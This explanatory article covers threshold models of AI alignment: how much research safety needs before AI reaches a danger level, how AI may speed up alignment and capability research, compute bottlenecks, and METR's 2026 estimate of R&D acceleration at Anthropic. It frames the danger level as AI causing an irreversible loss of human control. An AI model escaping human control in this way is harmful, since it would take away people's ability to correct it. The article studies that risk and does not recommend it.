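# Threshold models of AI alignment in which AI speeds up the research

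## The fixed-threshold model and its deadline

Threshold models of AI alignment use simple mathematics to describe a race between research that makes AI systems more powerful and research that makes them safe. They assume that safety takes a fixed amount of research, which people have to finish before AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Donors and researchers use them to ask how soon to spend money on safety and how much a delay in AI development would help. In the simplest version, safety research moves at a steady pace without help from AI. Other versions keep the fixed amount of research and the deadline, but AI speeds up the research as it improves, so much of the work may happen shortly before the deadline.

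### Alignment, capability and the danger level

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers intend, a definition close to the one the economist Li Gan gives in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Alignment differs slightly from control. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but good enough safety measures might also control an unaligned system, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out.

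Threshold models put an AI's capability, meaning what it can do, on a single scale so that they can define levels for it to reach. Gan's scale, for example, runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A single scale ignores the fact that real systems are far better at some things than at others.

The danger level is the capability at which a misaligned system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, which most writers take to be a loss of human control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a common definition of this loss, in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and nobody sees a clear way to regain control. It notes that the early literature treated this as a threshold event, in which a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not. According to the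 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts do not agree on which capabilities, or how much of them, a system would need to reach the threshold.

The research threshold is the fixed amount of alignment research that people must finish before AI capability reaches the danger level. A convenient measure of this research is the research unit, which is the amount the whole alignment field produces in one year without help from AI.

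### The total by the deadline

Research accumulates. If the field works at a speed of r units a year and AI reaches the danger level after T years, the total by then is r × T. (If the speed changes over time, the total is the sum of each year's output.) Write D for the research threshold. The project succeeds if

r × T ≥ D

and fails otherwise. The date of the danger level is therefore a deadline, and nothing else about AI development matters to the outcome.

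Suppose the field produces one unit a year, AI reaches the danger level at the end of year 6, and the threshold is 20 units. By the deadline the field has done 6 units, which is 14 short, so the project fails. It would succeed only if AI reached the danger level 14 years later or the field worked more than three times as fast.

With a known threshold, extra work provides full safety if it reaches the threshold and none if it falls short. The threshold in this example is 14 extra units away, so a donor who funded only 13 would not improve safety at all.

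### When nobody knows the threshold

But nobody knows the threshold, even roughly. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, worked out what follows from this for one-off problems in general, with research questions as the central case. He keeps the cliff. A problem has a difficulty D, and D resources solve it completely while anything less does not solve it at all. What changes is that the person deciding has only a spread of probabilities over D. For someone who cannot name even the order of magnitude, Cotton-Barratt proposes a spread that is flat on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling of the work covers the same amount of probability. If x is the smallest plausible difficulty and y the largest, the chance that z units are enough is

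ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the threshold in the running example can now lie anywhere from 1 to 1,000 units, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. It has the same one-in-three chance of lying between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and between 100 and 1,000. The field still does 6 units by the deadline, so its chance of success is ln 6 / ln 1000 = 1.79 / 6.91, or about 26 percent.

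| Units done by the deadline | Outcome if the threshold is known to be 20 | Chance of success if it lies between 1 and 1,000 | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | failure | 26% | 2.2 points |
| 12 | failure | 36% | 1.2 points |
| 20 | success | 43% | 0.7 points |
| 32 | success | 50% | 0.4 points |
| 100 | success | 67% | 0.1 points |

Every unit of work now has some value, because it might be the one that crosses the threshold. The gain from each additional unit shrinks roughly as 1/z. The expectation rises smoothly, although the outcome still changes abruptly at the threshold. Someone who later learned the true threshold would revise the 26 percent to either 0 or 100 percent.

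Treating the threshold as known can badly exaggerate what a large push would achieve. If the threshold is 20, fourteen extra units take the project from certain failure to certain success, but with the uncertain threshold they raise its chance of success from 26 percent to 43 percent. Fin Moorhouse's *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) makes the general point that the wider the uncertainty, the less likely any particular effort is to make the difference. Treating the threshold as known can also lead people to undervalue small contributions. A donor who could fund one unit and was sure that the threshold was 20 would keep the money, although with the uncertain threshold that unit would raise the chance of success by about two percentage points.

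The 26 percent figure depends much more on the bottom of the assumed range than on the top. Cotton-Barratt suggests that someone who is really ignorant of a problem's difficulty should put no more than about 30 percent of the probability on any factor of ten. The range from 1 to 1,000 units puts a third on each, which is slightly too confident by that test. Raising the top to about 2,150 units satisfies the test and lowers the chance of success only to 23 percent. But if the range runs from 5 to 5,000 units, the probability that six units would be enough is less than 3 percent.

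The formula also assumes that the problem has a solution. When a reader raised this, Cotton-Barratt replied that one can multiply the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. A one-in-five chance that alignment is impossible would lower the 26 percent to about 21 percent. If the field has done six units of work without succeeding, and would have recognised success, then thresholds of up to six units can be ruled out, and the chance that the next unit suffices rises from 2.2 to 3 percent.

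### How large the threshold might be

*How hard a problem is alignment?* (Roger Dearnaley, 2026) compares alignment with past engineering efforts in person-years of work, using estimates made by language models. They put the alignment work done since 2001 at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and the Apollo programme, including the rocketry that led up to it, took more than 3 million. Dearnaley thinks alignment probably lies between these two in size. His gut feeling is that the field is about 10 percent done, or perhaps 20 percent excluding the routine, detailed work.

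If a field has done 10,000 person-years of work in total and has grown by 20 percent a year (the rate Dearnaley uses), it now does roughly 1,700 person-years a year, which is one research unit. A problem as hard as steam-engine safety would then need another 3 to 12 units, and one as hard as Apollo about 2,000. The guess that 10 percent of the work is done implies about 50 more. The range from 1 to 1,000 is therefore not unreasonable, though the inputs are very uncertain. In some cases the language models' ranges for the work done so far barely overlapped. Continued growth of the field would help in the running example, but not enough. At 20 percent a year, six years yield about ten units instead of six, which is still half of the 20 needed in the known-threshold case.

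One of Dearnaley's expectations fits the logarithmic spread badly. He thinks a large amount of painstaking work will come near the end, when researchers know what to do and are reducing the chance of failure, as happened with steam engines and Apollo. Cotton-Barratt says his approximation breaks down in such cases because a predictable chunk of work sets a minimum difficulty, so if ten units of that work are unavoidable, six units cannot be enough.

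Other people doubt that much is left to do. Transformer reported in *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress. Someone with that view thinks the field has probably already passed the threshold. A range that starts at one more unit excludes that possibility.

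### An uncertain deadline, and Dickens's model

The date when the danger level arrives is also uncertain, which affects where extra work does the most good. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) treats both the difficulty and the deadline as unknown. An extra unit of work adds less when more other work is done, so it adds the most if the deadline comes early. In the running example, one more unit adds 2.2 points if the danger level arrives in year 6, and 0.7 if it arrives in year 20. The median guesses Cotton-Barratt collected from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute implied that extra work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years was about three times as valuable as work aimed at the five decades after that, even though the colleagues mostly thought early arrival much less likely. In a variant where today's work attracts more work later, work aimed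 at the later period came out slightly more valuable.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Michael Dickens, 2021) builds a full model on the same two unknowns. Donors who care about AI safety hold a fixed pot of money and act as one. Once a decade they decide how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. At some point artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. If research spending has reached the required amount by then, all goes well and the donors can use whatever money remains. Otherwise, everyone dies. AGI corresponds to the danger level, and dollars correspond to research units.

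The model has six inputs: the starting capital, the rate of return on investments, and a median and standard deviation for each of two unknowns, the research spending that safety requires and the date of AGI. Both unknowns follow log-normal distributions, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Dickens chose this shape because it allows a real chance that an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. For example, a person whose median date is 30 years away can still think 300 years possible.

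Spending early protects against an early AGI. Waiting lets the money grow, so that it buys more research in total and leaves more over at the end. Dickens had a computer search for the schedule that balances the two:

- With even odds of AGI by about 2050, which is what surveys of experts suggested at the time, spending peaks at around 3 percent of capital a year.
- With a median date a century away, donors spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 percent a year.
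- With a median date ten years away, they spend 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent a year afterwards, if AGI has still not come.

Shorter timelines call for faster spending, but never more than 5 percent a year, even for the shortest of these timelines. The rate stays this low largely because the model places value on leftover money. In an earlier draft, Dickens minimised only the chance of extinction, and the best schedule was much faster, in some cases spending the whole budget at once. Shorter timelines called for faster spending in that draft too.

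The inputs are also out of date. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), Dickens used a simpler model of his own giving, with no research threshold. He assumed a median timeline of seven years and found that he should give away about 20 percent of his starting wealth in the first year. Other models of when funders should spend give different rates. For example, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer (2022), gives 5 to 35 percent a year.

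In Dickens's 2021 model, AI does no research, and AI progress only sets a deadline. A dollar spent in the last decade before AGI buys exactly as much research as a dollar spent today, so the only benefit of waiting is the return on investments.

### Partial success and moving requirements

In a model with a single fixed threshold, research that falls just short does nothing to reduce the risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese instead assumes that every year of research helps. He guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Six years of work would therefore lower the risk from 50 to 44 percent, and the problem would count as solved after about fifty years, when the risk was near 1 in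 1,000. McAleese calls his numbers very uncertain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models gradual progress, but with diminishing returns. The probability of a safe AGI rises quickly with the first years of research, then more slowly as it approaches certainty.

Such curves look much like the one that an uncertain threshold produces, and for a donor choosing how much to give they may lead to similar advice. They rest on a different picture of the world, however. In McAleese's model a field that is nearly done has made AI nearly safe. In the threshold model it has made no difference, and nobody may know it. (A threshold can also come out of a smooth model, as when Gan derives a minimum stock of safety knowledge from a cap on monthly risk.)

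Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to measuring the requirement in years of work. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that scientific communities usually settle on wrong theories first and correct them only when the evidence forces them to. For superintelligent AI, the decisive evidence would come from a system past the danger level, and nobody would survive to use it. They think that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough and that three hundred years without retries would very likely end in the wrong answer. If they are right, no value of D describes the problem, because more work of the same kind does not supply the missing feedback. Someone who thinks that experiments on weaker systems carry over to stronger ones can reject this conclusion,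 and a threshold model needs something like that to be true.

The requirement may also grow as AI becomes more capable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* notes that whether safety measures are sufficient depends on how capable the system is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a toy model with this feature, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It compares the most capable system a developer could handle safely with the most capable system the developer has built, and the developer is safe only while the first is more capable than the second. A fixed threshold is the special case in which the requirement jumps from zero to D at the danger level and then stays there. Suppose instead that 20 units are enough to make the systems of year 6 safe, but the systems of year 7 need 25. A field that had 20 units in year 6 and kept adding one unit a year would be four units short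 in year 7.

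## Research speed that rises with AI capability

If alignment research advances at a steady one unit a year, every year before the deadline contributes the same amount. Once AI systems can do part of the research, some years contribute more than others. The usefulness level is the AI capability at which AI help starts to speed up alignment research noticeably, and the window is the range between that level and the danger level. The window's width is the difference in capability between the two levels, and its length is the time AI takes to get from one to the other.

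The alignment multiplier is how many times faster alignment research goes with AI help than without it. It equals 1 until the window opens. If the field works at r units a year without AI, and the multiplier at time t is a(t), the total by the deadline T is

total = ∫₀ᵀ r × a(t) dt

The integral adds up the research output at each moment until AI reaches the danger level. If the multiplier stays at 1, the formula gives r × T again.

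In the running example, the danger level still arrives at the end of year 6. Suppose the window opens at the end of year 4, and the multiplier then grows exponentially from 1 to 30, doubling about every five months. The first four years yield 4 units. The window yields

(30 − 1) × 2 / ln 30 ≈ 17 units

so the total is 21, compared with 6 when AI did no research. If the threshold is known to be 20, the project now succeeds with one unit to spare. If the threshold may lie anywhere from 1 to 1,000, the chance of success rises from 26 to 44 percent.

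Most of this research comes very late. One year before the deadline, the multiplier is only 5.5. The last six months yield about 10 units, nearly half the total, and the final month alone yields 2.3, more than the field produced in its first two years. If AI reached the danger level one month earlier than expected, the project would miss a threshold of 20 units.

The result also depends on the shape of the curve. A multiplier that rose from 1 to 30 in a straight line would yield 31 units in the same two years, because it would spend more of that time at high values. One that stayed at 1 and jumped to 30 for the last month would yield 4.4. With exponential growth, a final value of 10 gives about 8 units and a final value of 100 gives 43. A forecast that AI will eventually make alignment research thirty times faster is therefore of little use for estimating how much research people will get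 done, unless it also includes how long before the danger level the speed-up arrives.

### An earlier window or a shorter one

In the model without AI help, only the date when AI reaches the danger level mattered, but when AI speeds up the research, two forecasts that both move this date a year earlier can have very different consequences.

Suppose first that AI progress is a year ahead of schedule, so the same two-year window runs from the end of year 3 to the end of year 5. The field loses one year of unaided work, or one unit, which leaves a total of 20 and a 43 percent chance of success.

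Now suppose that the window opens at the end of year 4, as originally expected, but lasts one year instead of two. The multiplier climbs to 30 twice as fast, so the window yields 8.5 units instead of 17. The total falls to 12.5 units and the chance of success to 37 percent. AI reaches the danger level at the end of year 5 with either the earlier window or the shorter one. But if the threshold were known to be 20, the project would just succeed with the earlier window and fall 7.5 units short with the shorter one.

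### Work that AI cannot speed up

A multiplier of 30 for the whole of alignment research is a strong assumption, because it allows no part of the work to lag behind. Let b be the share of the work that AI cannot speed up, and let AI do everything else s times faster. The multiplier for the whole is then

a = 1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

Programmers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed and the rest goes 30 times faster, research as a whole goes only 7.7 times faster, and no improvement in AI can make it more than 10 times faster. In the running example, keeping a tenth of the work at human speed cuts the window's output by more than half, from 17 units to 8. The total is then 12, and the chance of success is 36 percent.

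The formula treats the slow tenth as something the field needs in fixed proportion to everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models automated AI research more flexibly. Research consists of many tasks, some of which only humans can do. As AI takes over the others, human researchers move their time to the tasks that remain, and a surplus of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. With L human researchers, a human-only share of tasks h and unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed

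L × h^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how well tasks substitute for each other. When h is a tenth and σ is 0, meaning no substitution at all, the ceiling is again 10 times the human-only speed. At Tadepalli's central value of σ, 0.61, it is about 370 times. That value comes from a model of AI-driven economic growth, and Tadepalli allows anything from 0 to 0.83, so the same tenth could be a severe obstacle or hardly matter.

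The human-only share may also shrink during the window. Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert and assumes that AI can do everything up to a certain length. Tadepalli then fits a curve to the lengths of 96 tasks from the evaluation organisation METR and finds that each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. One doubling would reduce a human-only share of 10 percent to 4 percent, which would raise the strictest version of the ceiling from 10 to 25. However, this calculation is about AI research in general, and METR's tasks have answers that someone can score. It would be too optimistic for any part of alignment research that is hard for reasons other than length.

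In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating work that people can check through experiments or formal methods. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual alignment research, which people can't test in either way. He proposes doing a huge amount of the checkable work first and using it to help automate the conceptual work safely. If that works, the multiplier might rise early, level off while conceptual questions hold up progress, and then rise again. If the second rise comes after AI reaches the danger level, the field has to finish the conceptual work at close to human speed.

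Supervision is another possible bottleneck. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two pictures. In the additive picture, humans do some of the research, AI does more, and success depends only on whether the total is large enough. The integral above works this way. In the multiplicative picture, human experts manage AI researchers, and output depends on how well they direct the work and judge the results. The multiplier then depends on human understanding as well as AI capability, so two fields with the same AI systems could produce very different amounts of research. One commenter doubted that expert supervision would stay a bottleneck for long, and expected the bigger obstacle to be that developers could not safely deploy their more powerful models.

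### More AI researchers, limited computing power

AI may make research labour plentiful. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the chips used to train an AI system can afterwards run many copies of it. His toy calculation gave 40 million steps of computation a second. Even if an AI needed a thousand steps to match one second of a researcher's thought, this would equal the work of 40,000 researchers, whereas AI companies then had only hundreds of people advancing their best models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, puts the eventual figure in the millions. It adds that the first systems able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of a human's, in which case ten million of them would do only as much as a few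 thousand experts.

But a thousand times the labour would produce less than a thousand times the progress, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Economists call the duplication "stepping on toes" and usually represent it with an exponent λ between 0 and 1, so that n times the labour gives n^λ times the speed. If λ is 1/2, thirty times the labour makes research only 5.5 times as fast. A window in which AI labour grew to thirty times the human level would then yield about 5 units instead of 17, and reaching a multiplier of 30 would take 900 times the labour. That may still be achievable if Davidson is right about the chips.

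Published models differ in how much they allow for diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include diminishing returns to parallel labour as an input. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* uses a simpler conversion, in which 100 tokens of AI output (a token is a word or part of one) produce as much alignment progress as one second of a human researcher's work. This fixed rate holds only if the millionth copy of the AI is as useful as the first. Gan applies diminishing returns to computing power. In that model, half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half is assumed, not measured, to grow with the square root of the share of compute the lab gives it. Raising that share from 5 percent to 100 percent, a twentyfold increase, therefore speeds up learning by a factor of only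 2.7.

Compute can be a bottleneck because researchers have to test many of their ideas on chips. Davidson described a common view among economists that such bottlenecks would limit the effect of abundant AI labour. In an extreme version of this view, no amount of labour could make progress more than two or three times faster. If this held for alignment research, a two-year window could yield at most six units of research.

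Whether there is such a ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can make up for scarce compute with more thought. Extra labour alone can keep raising the speed if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1 the speed approaches a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the limit with a curve that flattens as labour grows and compute stays fixed. The height of the ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and compute have equal weight, research can go at most 32 times faster with an elasticity of 0.83, the value behind Forethought's curve, but only twice as fast with an elasticity of 0.5.

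Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from the choices of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they looked at how strongly the companies shifted from staff towards compute. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which means no ceiling. They then counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, because such experiments become more expensive as models grow. The estimate dropped to about zero, which means extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

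Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate.

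Forethought offers several reasons to think abundant AI labour could get around a shortage of compute. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers could find errors before an experiment starts, stop it once the important results are in, and learn more from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. These are reasons to doubt a cap of two or three, but Forethought expects the workarounds to slow progress.

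### When AI speeds up capability research as well

In the models so far, AI transforms alignment research without changing the date at which capability reaches the danger level. That is hard to believe, since a system that can do alignment research can probably also help build its successor. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if capability grows twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to use the AI systems at any given level before more capable ones replace them.

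The capability multiplier is how many times faster capability research, the research that makes AI more capable, goes with AI help than without it. The two multipliers are easier to combine if we track capability instead of time. Let c be AI's progress since the window opened, measured in years of unaided capability research. The window in the running example has a width of 2 because AI would take two years to cross it if capability research got no AI help.

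At capability c, let the capability multiplier be k(c) and the alignment multiplier a(c). AI passes through a small step dc in a time of dc / k(c). During that time the alignment field produces a(c) units a year. The research it completes on this step is therefore a(c) × dc / k(c), and over a window of width w the total is

window yield = ∫₀ʷ a(c) / k(c) dc

(For a field that produces r units a year without AI, the result is multiplied by r.) Gan uses the same change of variable to add up risk, multiplying the risk at each level of capability by the time AI spends at that level.

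If the two multipliers are equal at every level, they cancel, and the yield is w, the same as the field would have produced without AI. In the running example, if both multipliers rise from 1 to 30, the window shrinks from 24 months to about 7. Alignment researchers work up to thirty times faster, but AI reaches the danger level so much sooner that they complete only two units, which again brings the total to 6.

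The cancellation depends on the ratio between the multipliers, not on their size or the shape of their curves. The table compares several possibilities, and in each the larger multiplier rises from 1 to 30, exponentially with capability.

| What AI speeds up | Months from end of year 4 to danger level | Units in that time | Total units | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 26% |
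| Alignment research only | 24 | 17.1 | 21.1 | 44% |
| Both equally | 7 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 26% |
| Both, but the alignment multiplier is the square root of the capability multiplier | 7 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 23% |
| Both, but the capability multiplier is the square root of the alignment multiplier | 12 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 32% |
| Both, but a tenth of alignment research stays at human speed | 7 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 24% |
| Both, but a tenth of capability research stays at human speed | 9 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 29% |
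| Capability research only | 7 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 22% |

When the alignment multiplier is the square root of the capability multiplier, it still reaches 5.5 by the end of the window. Alignment researchers would see their work going faster than ever, but they would finish less of it before the danger level than if AI had sped up neither field. A measured speed-up in alignment research is therefore not evidence that AI is improving the odds unless one also knows how much AI is speeding up capability research.

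Even the favourable square-root case gives only 9 units, less than half of the 21 the field produces when AI speeds up alignment alone. To reach a threshold of 20, the field would have to produce 16 units in a window of width 2, so the alignment multiplier would have to average eight times the capability multiplier.

The formula also shows why a window's length in months can be misleading. Suppose the window covered twice the range of capability, and the two multipliers stayed equal and kept growing at the same rate. The window would last only about a week longer, because AI would advance through the added range so quickly. But that week would still yield two more units of research, as much as the field produces in two ordinary years.

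### Which multiplier is likely to be larger

One reason AI may speed up capability research more than alignment research is that AI systems improve fastest at work that someone can score. A capability researcher can often see within hours whether a change raised a benchmark result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. The clearest case is what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. If it makes up a tenth of alignment work and capability research has nothing like it, the total is 5.3 units, again below the 6 the field would produce without AI.

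Gan's scenario goes further in this direction. AI takes 18 months to go from the bottom of Gan's capability scale to the top, and covers the upper half in the last three months. Over the 18 months, the speed of capability research rises 28-fold. It rises tenfold because AI becomes a better researcher, and another 2.8-fold because compute grows eightfold. The productivity of safety research, for a given share of compute, does not rise with capability. Gan chose these values to illustrate the model, and also tries a version in which safety productivity triples. In the running example, an alignment multiplier that rose to 3 while the capability multiplier rose to 30 would add just 0.8 units during the window.

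There are also reasons to expect bottlenecks to slow capability research more than alignment research. Training a new frontier system can take months, and alignment researchers can keep using the existing one in the meantime. Forethought thinks developers could shorten training by using some of the gains from better algorithms to finish sooner instead of training a larger system. If efficiency improved thirtyfold, for instance, they could train a system ten times larger in a third of the time. This would weaken the bottleneck, but the remaining delay would still fall mainly on capability. Some alignment research is also theoretical and needs little compute. If the pessimistic estimate by Whitfill and Wu is right, a shortage of large experiments would hold back capability research more than this theoretical work. It would also hold back alignment research that needs experiments on the most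 capable models.

Capability growth also depends on the supply of chips, which AI researchers may not be able to speed up much within a few months. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the recent growth in the length of tasks AI can do, and that growth in compute accounts for the rest. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic part, by a factor of k, capability grows 0.54 + 0.46k times as fast as it would without AI. With both kinds of research otherwise sped up equally, the window in the running example now lasts almost ten months and yields 3.4 units, for a total of 7.4. This improvement is limited because the ratio between the multipliers cannot rise above 1/0.46, or about 2.2, however large they become.

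The eventual size of the multipliers depends on whether AI progress accelerates itself. Forethought illustrates this with a single AI researcher that needs two months to find an improvement that doubles the efficiency of its software. The same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes three times as much work, the pair need three months, and progress gradually slows. If it takes only one and a half times as much, they need a month and a half, and progress keeps accelerating. In general, progress accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles software performance. Forethought's best guess, allowing for fixed hardware, is that each doubling of research brings between half a doubling and two doublings of performance.

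Tadepalli reaches a similarly uncertain answer with two conditions instead of one. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough and also becomes efficient enough at the tasks it already does. Each condition requires a value above 1, and the central estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second. Both values exceeded 1 in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli does not treat this as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from a period before AI did much of the research.

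Such an acceleration would not change the result when the two multipliers are equal, but it would magnify any difference between them. If the capability multiplier rose to 1,000 and the alignment multiplier only to the square root of that, about 32, the window would yield 0.6 units, down from 1.0 when the peak was 30. If the two multipliers were swapped, the yield would rise from 5 units to almost 18.

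The result also depends on when AI begins to speed up each kind of research. The example assumes that both speed up at the same moment. If AI helps capability researchers earlier, the window opens sooner, which leaves less time for alignment research beforehand. For example, if capability research went twice as fast from the end of year 3, the window would open six months sooner and the alignment field would do half a unit less research.

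Developers can change the ratio by moving resources, though rivalry may discourage this. In Gan's scenario, a lab running at full speed spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety. Moving five percentage points from capability to safety would double safety compute and cut capability compute by a tenth. If the speed of each kind of research grows with the square root of its compute, the ratio rises by about half. If the multipliers are otherwise equal, the window in the running example would then yield three units instead of two.

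## How much AI speeds up alignment research in practice

The amount of research done in the window depends on the ratio between the alignment multiplier and the capability multiplier. In November 2026 METR published an outside estimate of something close to the capability multiplier at Anthropic. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for alignment research, so people have to estimate one from studies of related measures, such as the length of tasks AI can finish or how much company staff think it raises their productivity.

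### Capability research at Anthropic

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying company data and interviewing about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

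The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This calculation includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. The blogger Zvi quotes the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

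A capability multiplier compares research with AI help to research without it at the same moment. METR instead compared two periods, and other things besides AI help changed between them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI help alone would make capability grow roughly 1.7 times as fast.

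AI probably speeds up the research itself by more than this, because part of the growth in capability comes from additional chips. If better algorithms account for 46 percent of normal growth, as in the estimate Tadepalli uses, research on them must be going about 2.6 times as fast to produce an overall speed-up of 1.7 (0.54 + 0.46 × 2.6 ≈ 1.7). METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would imply a research speed-up of between 1.5 and 4.5. These figures may be slightly low, since Anthropic's researchers presumably had some help from AI in the earlier period too.

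Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

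The philosopher Toby Ord reads the public scores differently, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump leaves progress only 1.4 times as fast. Under the assumptions used above, algorithmic research would then be about 1.7 times as fast instead of 2.6. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

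Other estimates are lower. Zvi gives two from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. They are at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku estimate because METR included newer internal models. The change appears much smaller in OpenAI's numbers. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for the industry since late 2024. That is only 17 percent faster, but the two periods overlap, so the baseline also includes part of any acceleration in the past year.

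All of these indices rely on tasks whose answers are easy to mark. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warns that other work may not have sped up as much. METR adds that scores can miss progress. AI's scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though it has begun to solve famous open problems.

METR's result is evidence on whether a shortage of compute would cancel the benefit of abundant AI labour. Anthropic's labour grew much faster than before while its training compute did not, yet progress roughly doubled. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, including some that economists have defended. The result is also hard to reconcile with the more pessimistic estimate by Whitfill and Wu, in which extra labour achieves nothing without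 more experiments. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck at somewhat higher speeds. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it is not confident.

### Why staff give much higher figures

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. The estimates came from informal Slack polls. METR treated them as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

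Researchers have good reasons to distrust such answers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a trial in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools made them faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up.

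People may also answer different questions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they created with AI, which can differ from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. The AI saved a week on that task, but without it the researcher might never have built a dashboard, and the research may be no further along.

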